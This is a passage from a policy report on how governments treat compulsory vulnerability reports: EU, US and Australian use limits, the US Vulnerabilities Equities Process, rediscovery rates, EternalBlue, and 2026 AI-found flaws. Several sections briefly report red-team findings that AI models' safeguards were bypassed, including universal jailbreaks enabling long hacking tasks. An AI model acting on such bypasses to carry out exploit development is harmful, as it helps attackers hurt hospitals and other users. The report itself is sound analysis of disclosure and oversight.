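The critics also got part of what they wanted on timing through a later regulation, which lets the first national team delay passing a notice to the others. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) allows this when the cybersecurity risks of sharing outweigh the benefits and restrictions on handling the notice would not be enough. At least one of four further conditions must hold:

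- The manufacturer expects to provide a fix or other protection within 72 hours.
- The notice contains enough information to build an exploit.
- The team can share a partial version that is sufficient for the other teams to protect people.
- The team is acting as a go-between in a coordinated disclosure that is still under way.

The X-ray flaw fits the second condition well. Even a general description, such as "the program does not check passwords when someone opens an image by its address", reveals the whole attack. The first team could therefore hold back the notice until the update came out on day 30. The Commission concedes that some notices could let people with limited skills build an exploit without further research, though it expects this to be rare.

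A team can also withhold a notice from one country's team if a cyberattack or poor security there casts doubt on its ability to keep secrets. The examples given of poor security are a shortage of resources and outdated software. A team worried about another country's spies would find this clause hard to use, since a government can exploit what it learns and still keep it secret.

These delays are optional and do not reduce what the first team or ENISA receives. To keep details from ENISA, the manufacturer has to invoke "particularly exceptional circumstances" in its 72-hour notice. It can do this if hackers have exploited the flaw only in the first team's country, or if sharing the information would pose an imminent high cybersecurity risk or harm that country's essential interests. ENISA then receives only an outline, and it can recommend but not order that the team share the full notice.

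This exception reduces the risk of leaks by leaving the details with a single government. But it also gives that government exclusive knowledge of the flaw, which a hacking agency would want. A state cannot invoke the exception itself, but it could press a company to do so, and the company could cite the national interest ground as an acceptable reason.

European Commission minutes record that neither the European Parliament nor the member states' Council objected to the regulation on delays.

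### The first three months

The platform opened on time on September 11, but ENISA published its web address only the day before, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide. ENISA has since updated the platform repeatedly, including to version 1.3 on November 4.

ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that companies have to enter notices through the website because their own systems cannot yet submit them automatically. A person who registers as a company's representative can file up to 20 notices before the national team has verified the connection. This keeps paperwork from delaying urgent warnings, but it could let an impostor waste officials' time with false ones.

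ENISA has postponed voluntary reporting without setting a date. When it starts, researchers and other outsiders will be able to use the platform to report vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited yet. A government building a stockpile would find those reports more valuable than the compulsory ones, because attackers might not know about the flaws.

Under the Act, if someone other than the manufacturer reports a flaw that hackers are exploiting, the national team must tell the manufacturer without undue delay. In China, one foreign manufacturer told Cary and Del Rosso that it received no such reports. The Act's safeguard is useful, but it does not cover flaws that nobody has exploited, which are the ones a government would most want to keep.

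ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page does not give the number of notices so far or how often teams have delayed them. More information may come by September 2028, when ENISA's first report on trends and the Commission's review of the platform are due. The review must cover how delays affect sharing, but neither document has to examine whether governments used notices for hacking.

### American lists of permitted uses

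In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in sectors such as health care and energy to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. The Act itself limits how agencies may use the reports, so those limits do not depend on the details of the rule.

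Under the U.S. Code, federal agencies may use the reports "solely for" listed purposes. The first is "a cybersecurity purpose", which federal law defines as protecting information systems, or the information on them, from threats and vulnerabilities. Agencies may also use a report to identify a cyber threat or "a security vulnerability", or to respond to certain threats, such as those of death or serious economic harm.

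On an ordinary reading, this bars most offensive use. Suppose an American hospital reports that hackers got in through its X-ray software. CISA could use the report to warn other hospitals. The NSA could not use it to steal files from a foreign ministry's clinic, because that would not protect anyone's information system or serve any of the other permitted purposes.

The limit has gaps, though. An agency could argue that breaking into the thieves' server was a way to protect hospitals. It could also use a reported flaw to get into a terrorist's computer and stop a specific attack, which many people would consider a good use. Identifying a vulnerability is a permitted purpose too, so an agency might use a report to locate the flaw, do its own study of the product, and then claim that its exploit came from that research. A court or inspector would have to decide whether the limit still applied.

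Even so, CIRCIA's list of permitted uses is narrower than the Moran bill's exception for AI reports. The Moran bill would let an agency act against any "risk to the national security", whereas CIRCIA requires a specific threat for the uses that go beyond cybersecurity.

A separate CIRCIA clause protects the company that files a report. According to the text in PolicyRisk's *Domestic Security*, governments "shall not use" information to regulate a company, including by taking enforcement action, if they obtained it solely from that company's report. The clause makes an exception where a regulator has expressly let companies use CISA reports to meet its own reporting requirements. This clause would not help the foreign clinic. The protection for people other than the reporter comes from the word "solely" in the list of purposes.

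The list matters because other agencies will receive reports quickly. According to the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, CISA must make each report available within 24 hours to the agencies that oversee the relevant sector. For defence contractors, that agency is the Department of Defense, which contains the NSA and Cyber Command. CIRCIA therefore relies much more on limiting what agencies do with a report than on limiting who sees it.

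The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, an older law in the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity* (2024) chapter, uses the same method for voluntary reports. It encourages companies to share signs of attacks, such as the address of a hacker's server or a method of exploiting a vulnerability. Federal agencies may use this information "solely" for cybersecurity and a list of other purposes, including prosecuting some crimes. The law also limits how agencies may use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities. Like CIRCIA, it bars ordinary offensive use without naming it.

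The 2015 law had an expiry date. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November with a short extension. After a lapse, the law's limits still apply to information that companies shared beforehand. An AI law with an expiry date would need the same provision, or a government could wait for the limits on old reports to expire.

### Australia's limits on its signals agency

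The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) helps Australian organisations recover from cyberattacks, but also collects foreign intelligence and hacks targets overseas. Reporting to an agency with both jobs is risky because a company that asks for help may have to describe exactly how the attackers got in.

Companies were more immediately worried that regulators would use what they told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) against them. A law creating a "limited use obligation" for ASD took effect in late November 2024, according to the agency's *Limited use obligation is now law* (2024). A parallel law set similar limits for the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who manages the government's response to major incidents.

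According to its heading, the key section of the amended Intelligence Services Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) lets ASD communicate the information only for "permitted cyber security purposes". Other sections limit "secondary use" by people who receive the information from ASD and restrict its use as evidence. Breaking some of these rules can lead to a civil penalty.

The protection against enforcement is partial. Sparke Helmore's *The cyber security legislative package 2024 is finally here* says that under the coordinator's version, other agencies may use the information only for the purpose for which they received it. They cannot use it to start enforcement action, and it is not admissible in regulatory proceedings. But the law firm warns that this is not a "safe harbour", because regulators can still use their own powers to collect the same facts.

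These limits do much less to prevent offensive use. If an Australian clinic told ASD about the X-ray flaw, the privacy regulator would have trouble using the clinic's own account to punish it. But the key words restrict what ASD communicates, and do not expressly forbid ASD to use the flaw against a clinic abroad. ASD's hackers may work in the same organisation as the people who receive its reports, so a rule about sharing between agencies would be a weak safeguard.

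The law also prevents courts from forcing ASD's staff to testify about the protected information. This reassures a company that its request for help will not become evidence in a lawsuit, but it would make it harder for a victim to find out whether ASD had used a report for another purpose.

Like the 2015 American law, the Australian provisions are mainly meant to persuade companies to share information voluntarily. Companies deciding whether to call for help worry about fines and lawsuits, so the law addresses those fears. Foreign users of the same software have no part in that decision. A compulsory law is even less likely to protect them unless legislators set out to do so, because the government will get the reports anyway.

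### What a lack of public cases would mean

The two European letters warn of misuse but cite no case in which a government used a flaw from a compulsory report to attack someone. No such case could have existed under the Cyber Resilience Act, because its reporting duty was still three years away. EFF points out that hackers have stolen vulnerabilities from intelligence agencies. This is evidence that governments can lose what they hold, but it does not show that they would exploit companies' reports.

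If no European case becomes public in the next few months, that will be very weak evidence that governments are behaving well. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that at least one government is misusing the notices, and a 2% chance that such misuse would become public in the first three months. Three months without a public case should lower their estimate from 20% to 19.7%.

An audit by people with access to secret files would be far more informative. If it had a 50% chance of catching any misuse and found none, the estimated probability of misuse would fall from 20% to about 11%. The 2015 American law requires something like this. Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within the government, must report to Congress every two years on how agencies have used the information companies shared. The European Act's reporting articles have no equivalent requirement.

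Misuse in Europe would also be unusually hard to spot from outside, because somebody has always exploited the flaw before the company reports it. A new wave of attacks could come from the original hackers, from criminals who copied them, or from a government that read the notice. In China, companies also report flaws that nobody has used before, so an attack that began soon after such a report would be suspicious.

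Outsiders could still study the EU in some of the ways Cary and Del Rosso studied China. They could find out which national teams belong to intelligence services or share staff with them. They could also check whether flaws take longer to appear in the EU's public vulnerability database when one government has kept the details to itself. But the database normally lists a flaw only after a fix or other protection is available and the manufacturer agrees, so a delay might have an innocent cause.

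## How governments decide to keep or disclose a flaw, and what leaks have cost

The best-known process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it is the American Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which gives several departments a say. It would probably not cover most of the flaws that companies have to report, because it applies only when the maker doesn't already know about the flaw. It also cannot guarantee that a flaw the government keeps will stay secret, because someone else may find the same flaw or steal the government's copy.

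### How the American process began

*The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Healey, 2016) traces how the government has decided which flaws to disclose, using interviews and public records. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union used its own communications equipment, so American spies could break it without endangering Americans. The internet changed that because everyone began to use the same products. Even so, the NSA director alone decided which flaws to disclose until 2010, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the spy agencies, issued a policy giving other departments a say.

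A former White House official told Healey that the new process then went unused, and that the NSA kept deciding which flaws to disclose without other agencies. President Obama revived the process in January 2014, after Edward Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance, and made disclosure the default. The Trump administration published the charter in November 2017. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes it as a response to calls for transparency, which had increased after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools.

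### From discovery to decision

Suppose an NSA analyst finds the missing password check in the imaginary X-ray program before its maker does. To enter the process, a flaw must be newly discovered and not publicly known. The charter treats a flaw as newly discovered if the government found it after February 16, 2010, when the first policy took effect. The X-ray flaw qualifies, so it goes through these steps:

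1. The NSA tells the secretariat about the flaw and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it. The secretariat is also part of the NSA.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. Those with a stake in the flaw have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, their specialists meet within seven business days to look for a compromise.
4. If that fails, the Equities Review Board takes over. It meets monthly, or sooner in an emergency. It tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by majority vote.
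5. An agency that loses the vote can appeal through the National Security Council, where the president's senior advisers settle disputes between departments.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the NSA tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again every year.

A disputed flaw could therefore take about two months to reach the maker, even without an appeal. Getting it to the board could take 13 business days, the next meeting could be a month away, and telling the maker could take another seven business days.

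Ten bodies sit on the board: the Office of Management and Budget, ODNI, the CIA, and the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Energy, State and the Treasury. A White House cybersecurity official directs the process, and no companies or members of the public sit on the board. Healey puts Defense, the intelligence agencies and law enforcement among the users of flaws, and Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and the Treasury on the defensive side. That gives each side four votes, so State and the budget office could decide a close case. The division is rough, since Homeland Security has its own law enforcement agencies and the Defense Department has networks to protect.

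The charter lists four groups of considerations for the board. The first is defensive: how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do, and whether the maker could fix it and users would install the fix. The second is what spies, soldiers or police could do with the flaw, and whether they could get the same result another way. The third and fourth are the risks to the government's relations with companies and with other countries.

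The X-ray flaw should be an easy case for disclosure, because American clinics use the program and anyone who experiments with image addresses could find the mistake. A government has more reason to keep a flaw that takes very rare skill or an enormous computer to exploit. The NSA calls such flaws NOBUS, for "nobody but us".

The charter doesn't assign weights to the considerations, so two boards could reach opposite decisions on the same facts. The board can choose something between full disclosure and secrecy, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw or giving users protective advice without revealing the flaw.

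### Flaws that never reach the board

An agency can bypass the board if an agreement with a foreign or private partner restricts disclosure, or if the flaw is part of a sensitive operation. The details are in a classified annex. The agency reports these flaws to the board's chair, and the other members learn only how many there are.

The FBI benefited from such an agreement in 2016, when it paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI then said that it had not bought the technical details of the method and so had nothing to submit for review. Healey wanted the president to close this loophole and argues that the FBI should have told Apple about the flaw.

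Some flaws pose so little risk to Americans that keeping them is easy to defend. Healey's example is a zero-day in the S-400, a Russian air defence missile system. The 2010 policy would have let the CIA or NSA keep it without asking Homeland Security. The Shadow Brokers' first leak included flaws in a firewall made by Topsec, a Chinese military contractor. Few Americans use it, and few security researchers complained that the NSA had kept the flaws.

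### Whether a company's report enters the process

Under the charter, a flaw counts as publicly known if the product's maker knows about it, even if nobody else does. The process therefore does not cover flaws that companies report in their own products.

| What a company reports | Does the product's maker know? | Does the flaw enter the process? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in its own software | Yes | No |
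| A bypass of its own AI model's safeguards | Yes | No |
| A bypass that also works on a competitor's model | Not if nobody has told the competitor | Unclear |
| A flaw that its AI model found in another company's software | Not if nobody has told that company | Probably, unless an exception applies |

Leaving out the first two kinds makes sense if the only question is whether to tell the maker. But it means the board never considers whether an agency may exploit a reported flaw before users have the fix. The NSA could use the X-ray flaw for the 29 days between the company's report and the update without asking the board. Any limit would have to come from the reporting law or the rules that govern the NSA's operations.

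A bypass that works on several companies' models is harder to classify. The competitor does not know about it, but the charter excludes misuse of a product's existing features. A bypass usually consists of carefully chosen words typed into an ordinary chat box, which an agency could describe as such misuse.

The case for review is strongest when the flaw is in someone else's software. If an AI developer sent the Commerce Department a list of 50 unfixed vulnerabilities in hospital programs that the programs' makers did not know about, the department would have 50 zero-days. Having received the flaws rather than discovered them would be a weak reason to skip review, since Healey describes the 2010 policy as covering flaws that agencies bought as well as those they found. An agency could more easily avoid the board's review through a confidentiality agreement with the AI developer.

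The developer can avoid most of this uncertainty by telling the makers the same day it tells the government. The flaws then leave the government's process for deciding whether to disclose them, and the makers can start fixing them.

Under a separate rule for cryptography, an agency that finds a weakness in a cryptographic function the NSA has certified or approved must report it to the NSA, which takes responsibility for it and submits it to the process. This gives first access to the agency with the most to gain from keeping the weakness secret. It is also unclear who counts as the maker of an encryption method, because thousands of products may use the same published mathematics.

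### What the published numbers leave out

In fiscal year 2023, the US government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public through the process, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Twenty-nine were new that year. The other ten had first entered the process in earlier years, so reconsidering old decisions sometimes leads to disclosure. The report doesn't explain why the government changed its mind. The board may have decided that those flaws were too dangerous to keep, or agencies may have stopped needing them.

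ODNI did not know how many of the 39 flaws the makers had fixed, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. This is strange, since disclosing a flaw protects people only if someone fixes it.

The more serious omission is the number of flaws the government kept. If the board disclosed 39 of 43 flaws, it is strongly biased towards disclosure, but if it considered 500, it keeps nearly everything. The public gets only the appendix to a classified report. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that the full report, which goes to Congress's intelligence committees, includes the number of flaws submitted for review and the number excluded from review.

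The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. At that rate, the 39 disclosures in 2023 would imply that the government withheld about four flaws. That is close to Healey's 2016 estimate that the government was keeping a single-digit number each year and held dozens in total. He thought the NSA had probably kept dozens a year before 2014.

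These estimates may be too low. The 91% figure came from the agency it made look good, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the remaining 9% were. Healey relied partly on interviews with officials who took part in the process. Neither estimate can include flaws that agencies exclude from review.

The NSA's spending suggests a larger supply, at least in the past. The agency reportedly set aside $25.1 million to buy vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2013. Healey cites an estimate that this would have bought 100 to 625 of them. But at the prices DeSombre Bernsen heard about, $750,000 to $1 million for a good exploit, the same budget would buy only 25 to 33. Some purchases may also have replaced exploits that had stopped working, so a large budget does not necessarily mean a growing stockpile.

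### Processes in other countries

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published its equities process in November 2018, and its Canadian and Australian counterparts published theirs in 2019. All three processes start from a presumption of disclosure. They also leave most of the decision to an agency that both hacks and defends, whereas the American board at least gives formal votes to departments that do neither. China has not published a comparable process.

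### The chance that someone else finds it

Keeping a flaw is safest if nobody else will find it. If someone has a chance r of finding it in any given year, the chance that they find it within T years is:

1 − (1 − r)^T

The part in brackets is the chance that the flaw stays secret for one year. Raising it to the power T gives the chance that the flaw stays secret for T years, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that it becomes known within that time.

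Researchers' estimates of r differ widely. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND estimated in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) that outsiders publicly discover about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile each year. At that rate, they would discover 1 − 0.943^3, or about 16%, within three years. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated in *Taking Stock* (2017) that people independently find 15% to 20% of flaws at least twice within a year. The table adds an illustrative rate of 50%, which might apply if AI made flaws much easier to find.

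| Yearly rediscovery rate | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 6% | 16% | 25% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 15% | 39% | 56% |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 20% | 49% | 67% |
| 50% (illustrative) | 50% | 88% | 97% |

A government that held 50 flaws could expect others to find about three of them in a year at RAND's rate of 5.7%, ten at the higher rate of Herr and colleagues, and 25 at the illustrative rate of 50%. RAND's rate would let it reasonably claim that most of its secrets were safe for now, but the illustrative rate would not.

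### Why the estimates differ

The two studies looked at different kinds of flaw. Ablon and Bogart studied about 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, which they got from a private source they did not name. People who build exploits for a living want flaws that last, so they are likely to choose obscure ones. The flaws in their RAND collection survived 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted less than 18 months.

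Herr and colleagues studied more than 4,300 flaws in the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted cases in which different people had reported the same flaw. Many researchers study browsers and phones, partly because the makers pay for bug reports. These researchers often search the same code with similar tools, so they are more likely to find the same flaw than two people studying an obscure industrial controller.

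RAND's rate is therefore probably closer to the truth for flaws that a spy agency has chosen carefully, and the rate from Herr and colleagues is probably closer for ordinary bugs in popular software. A company's compulsory report could include either kind. A reporting law covers whatever flaws the company finds, so the average reported flaw may be easier to rediscover than the average flaw in a spy agency's collection.

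Neither study counts secret discoveries. If Russian intelligence found one of the flaws in RAND's collection and told nobody, the flaw would still look undiscovered. Herr and colleagues could count only flaws that at least one person had reported, and the count for each flaw ended when the software's maker fixed it, because nobody could find it after that. Both omissions make the measured rates lower than the true ones.

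The formula can also exaggerate the risk over several years, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose the average yearly rate is 20%, but half the flaws have a rate of 40% and the other half are so obscure that nobody will ever find them. After three years, others will have found 78% of the easy flaws and none of the obscure ones, or 39% overall, while the formula gives 49%. A flaw that has already stayed secret for five years is more likely to be one of the obscure ones, so it has a better than average chance of staying secret for a sixth.

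The formula also treats every rediscovery alike. If an honest researcher finds the X-ray flaw, the maker fixes it, the clinics become safer and the spies lose their access, but if a criminal finds it first, the clinics suffer because the government kept it secret. The board needs to know how likely a criminal is to find the flaw first, and neither study estimates that.

### The case for keeping some flaws

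Fortune (2016) reported that critics thought the American process was too restrictive. They argued that as more communications become encrypted, spies and police often cannot read the messages they intercept, so they need a flaw that lets them break into the device at one end. They warned that without investment in such methods, American intelligence would "run into quicksand around the world".

Hacking one suspect's phone may also harm everyone else less than the main alternative, which is to make companies weaken encryption for all their customers. But this argument only supports keeping a limited number of flaws for specific targets, not keeping every flaw in case it becomes useful.

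Another argument is that disclosure can be one-sided. If the NSA tells Microsoft about a flaw, Microsoft fixes it for everyone, including the Russian army, and Russia is unlikely to disclose flaws in return. When other states have stockpiled different flaws, the NSA loses an advantage by disclosing its own, and the flaws those states use remain unfixed. This argument is strongest when the rediscovery rate is low, as in RAND's estimate. At higher rates, stockpiles are more likely to overlap, so disclosing a flaw could also deprive a rival of it.

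Disclosure can also reveal past operations. Once a product's maker knows about a flaw, victims can search old records for signs that someone exploited it. A state that hears about this search may work out which of its computers the NSA has entered.

None of these arguments works well for a serious flaw in a product that American hospitals, banks or security companies depend on. The first Shadow Brokers leak contained 15 exploits, several of them apparently zero-days in Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet security products that were widely used in American companies and critical infrastructure. Healey concluded that the NSA almost certainly should have told the makers, and that keeping the flaws probably did not break Obama's policy directly but almost certainly violated its intent. The best defence he could find was that the agency might have been watching for signs that anyone else knew about the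 flaws, and would have warned the makers if it saw any.

### What AI-driven discovery changes

In September 2026, Healey and Daniel argued in *After the Flood* that AI will find so many vulnerabilities that the United States must change how it decides which ones to keep. Michael Daniel chaired the board under Obama and publicly defended the process at the time, so his support for changing it carries some weight.

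This year's numbers support their premise. Renee Dudley and Doris Burke of ProPublica, in an article republished by Techdirt, report that Anthropic's Mythos found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint in April 2026 alone. Those 231 bugs are almost six times as many flaws as the US government disclosed through the VEP in all of fiscal year 2023. A board that meets once a month could not debate each one. If American agencies use similar models to search for flaws, they will have to sort them faster or let the agency that finds a flaw decide in most cases, as the NSA did before 2010.

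Keeping a flaw is also becoming less worthwhile. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit vulnerabilities. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) suggests that spies may therefore lose the use of secret flaws faster than before. At a constant rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, a flaw would stay secret for about 17 years on average, compared with about two years at 50%.

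A yearly review would then be too slow. At the 50% rate, someone else has an even chance of finding a kept flaw before the board next looks at it. Reviewing the flaw every three months would cut the chance of rediscovery between reviews to about 16%, but more frequent review helps only if the board is willing to reverse its decision.

Using AI to find flaws could also weaken the case for disclosing them, because software makers are struggling to fix the flaws they already know about. A Microsoft manager described the company's engineers as being in "a mad dash" to keep up with Mythos. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Mythos so they can find and fix flaws. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), the project had disclosed 2,300 vulnerabilities in 392 open-source projects by about the start of September, and only 421 of them, or 18%, were known to have fixes.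 A volunteer who maintains one of these projects may take months to get to a new report.

Given this backlog, it makes sense to send the most dangerous flaws first, or to include a proposed fix with each report. But the backlog is a poor reason to keep a flaw secret, because attackers can use AI to find the flaw while the maker catches up. They may not need the newest model, since Niels Provos rediscovered Mythos bugs with older ones.

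The backlog could also bring back disasters like SQL Slammer, a worm that spread automatically through a common flaw. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026), Healey recalls that the investment bank where he worked cut itself off from the internet for a week in January 2003 because of the worm. He expects AI to make widespread vulnerabilities a main cause of incidents again. A government takes a much larger risk when it keeps a widespread flaw than when it keeps one in a rare product.

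### EternalBlue

The NSA kept one such flaw secret for years. The flaw was in Windows' system for sharing files and printers across a network, and it let an attacker take control of a computer without its user clicking on anything. The NSA's exploit for it was called EternalBlue. Former officials told *The Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had gathered a great deal of intelligence with it. They also said that staff had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft.

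If the NSA had used RAND's rate, it would have estimated about a 25% chance that somebody else would find the flaw within five years. Instead, the flaw got out through a leak. The Shadow Brokers appeared in August 2016 and began publishing and offering for sale tools they had taken from the NSA. How they got the tools has never become public. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, which released a fix on March 14, 2017. On April 14 the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to download.

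WannaCry followed on May 12, 59 days after the fix. The worm encrypted victims' files for ransom and used EternalBlue to spread between unpatched computers. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The British government put the cost to the health service at £92 million, and one estimate put worldwide losses at $4 billion. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

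On June 27, Russian military hackers released NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no real way to recover their files. It spread through EternalBlue and a related NSA exploit, as well as passwords it stole from infected machines. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million, and the shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

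The decision to keep the flaw is only partly to blame for this. North Korea and Russia launched the attacks. The fix had been available for 105 days when NotPetya appeared, and the worm also used stolen passwords, so it would have spread to some machines without EternalBlue. But if the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, most organisations would have replaced or updated their vulnerable computers long before 2017. Because of the NSA's secrecy, every organisation also had to install the fix within weeks of the warning.

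The value of the intelligence the NSA collected is secret, so nobody outside the government can tell whether it was worth the risk. But the rediscovery rate understates that risk. Attacks on this scale caused combined losses of about $14 billion, so even a 2% chance of a leak leading to them would have meant an expected cost of $280 million, mostly to people in other countries who had no say in the decision.

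Leaks also differ from rediscovery in that a thief can take a whole collection of flaws at once, while other people find them one at a time. A government that holds 50 flaws and has a 2% chance each year of losing them all would lose an average of one a year to theft, compared with three to rediscovery at RAND's rate. But most years would pass without a theft, and in the year one happened, defenders everywhere would have to deal with 50 new exploits.

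An agency can also reveal a flaw by using it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of NSA tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools after observing an NSA attack. An agency that exploits a flaw from a company's report could therefore reveal that flaw to the country it is attacking.

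Healey saw the Shadow Brokers' first leak as a reason to strengthen the process. The exploits in that leak dated from 2013, before Obama's reforms, and the 2010 policy did not require agencies to reconsider a flaw they had decided to keep. Under the 2017 charter, the board would have had to reconsider EternalBlue every year, though it might still have chosen to keep the flaw.

### When the government's own files leak

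The NSA lost tools it had made or bought, but a government can also lose information that companies were legally required to give it, as CISA discovered in January 2024.

CISA ran the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system where factories and other sites with dangerous chemicals reported which ones they held, as federal anti-terrorism rules required. Sites the government judged to be at high risk also had to submit assessments of their weaknesses, security plans, and personal details of people with access to sensitive areas. This information would be very useful to someone planning an attack on a chemical plant.

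Between January 23 and 26, a hacker got into the system through a flaw in a remote-access product made by Ivanti and installed a program for controlling the device. On January 19, CISA had ordered other civilian agencies to protect themselves against flaws in Ivanti's products.

CISA found no evidence that the hacker had copied any of the companies' data. The files were encrypted, and CISA said the hacker did not have access to the keys. But it could not rule out that someone had seen the submissions, and it told the companies about the possible exposure in June, about five months after the break-in. The case is evidence that a compulsory database can attract hackers and that a cybersecurity agency can fail to keep them out, but not that anyone used the contents.

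Companies have lost such records too. Former Microsoft employees told Reuters in 2017 that, in 2013, hackers had broken into the company's internal database of unfixed flaws. A company needs that database to repair its products, so some risk of theft is unavoidable. A copy in a government office adds a second target, and the EU's new reporting system can create up to 28 such copies.

Deleting old reports reduces what a thief can take. Congress let the chemical programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, six months before the hacker got in. CISA could no longer require companies to submit information, but it still had what they had already sent.

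## What the US government did with AI discoveries reported to it in 2026

In 2026 AI companies told the US government that their models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. This information would be worth far more to a spy than CISA's chemical files. After keeping it secret for what may have been months, the government publicly called for a faster switch to newer encryption, but it has not said which methods are weak.

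The 2026 reports are the first real test of how a government handles important AI discoveries that hardly anyone else knows about. They are only indirect evidence of how reporting laws would work, because companies made most of them voluntarily or at officials' request, not because an incident law required it. The companies also had a reason to cooperate, since the government had shown in June that it could take their models off the market.

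### Early access to new models

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before their release. The order expressly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

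The order set an August 1 deadline for designing a classified way to measure models' hacking skills. It assigned the work to the NSA, CISA, NIST, the Treasury and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which advises the president on cybersecurity. *Policy Pulse* explains that the results determine which models count as "covered frontier models" and so fall under the framework.

An agency can learn much more from early access to a model than from a report. If a developer reports that its model has found 50 vulnerabilities in hospital software, the agency learns of at most those 50. With access to the model, the agency could search other software and find flaws that the developer never hears about. It is unclear whether the framework allows this. The Information reported in early November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials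 would not release information about it.

The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to coordinate finding, checking and fixing vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for bug reports, warned that the clearinghouse might end up "collecting information, convening meetings, and then stalling". If that happened, the government would hold a list of unfixed vulnerabilities, even if nobody had meant to stockpile them.

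### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials were reacting to the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5. The models returned on July 1, after Anthropic blocked the technique.

Officials used what they had learned to restrict a product. This is close to the opposite of stockpiling, because a government that wanted to exploit the bypass would have wanted Anthropic to leave the model online and unchanged. However, by Anthropic's account, weaker models could do the same work, so officials gave up little by restricting this one. The case does not show what the government would do with a discovery that nobody else could make.

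OpenAI faced fewer obstacles in releasing its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On June 26 it released a preview to a small group of partners that the government had vetted. OpenAI said it had limited the release "at the government's request", and it told officials who the early testers were. The White House approved a wider release on July 8, and OpenAI released the model more widely the next day.

Britain's AISI had also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It found universal bypasses that let the model carry out long hacking tasks, including developing exploits, and often needed only hours to create a bypass. OpenAI disclosed this in the document it published with the model. *Policy Pulse* judges the finding arguably worse than Amazon's, yet the US government did not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol. Officials may have thought OpenAI's fixes were good enough, or they may have regretted their reaction to Fable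 5. They made both decisions at their own discretion, without a statute or public consultation to explain the standard.

In a December 6 Axios article, VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back "several" models and that the NSA examines unreleased ones more thoroughly than the public knows. He does not name his sources or the models, so some of these may be the June cases. He compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, and the Lawfare analysis calls it a licensing system in practice. Because the government can block a developer's next product, the developer's reporting of discoveries to it is voluntary only in a limited sense.

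### What the models found

Anthropic and OpenAI described the cryptographic weaknesses in a joint statement on December 5. Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They also said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Those standards are newer encryption methods that rely on different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers.

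The companies did not name the affected methods or the models. Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding how and exactly when they found the weaknesses.

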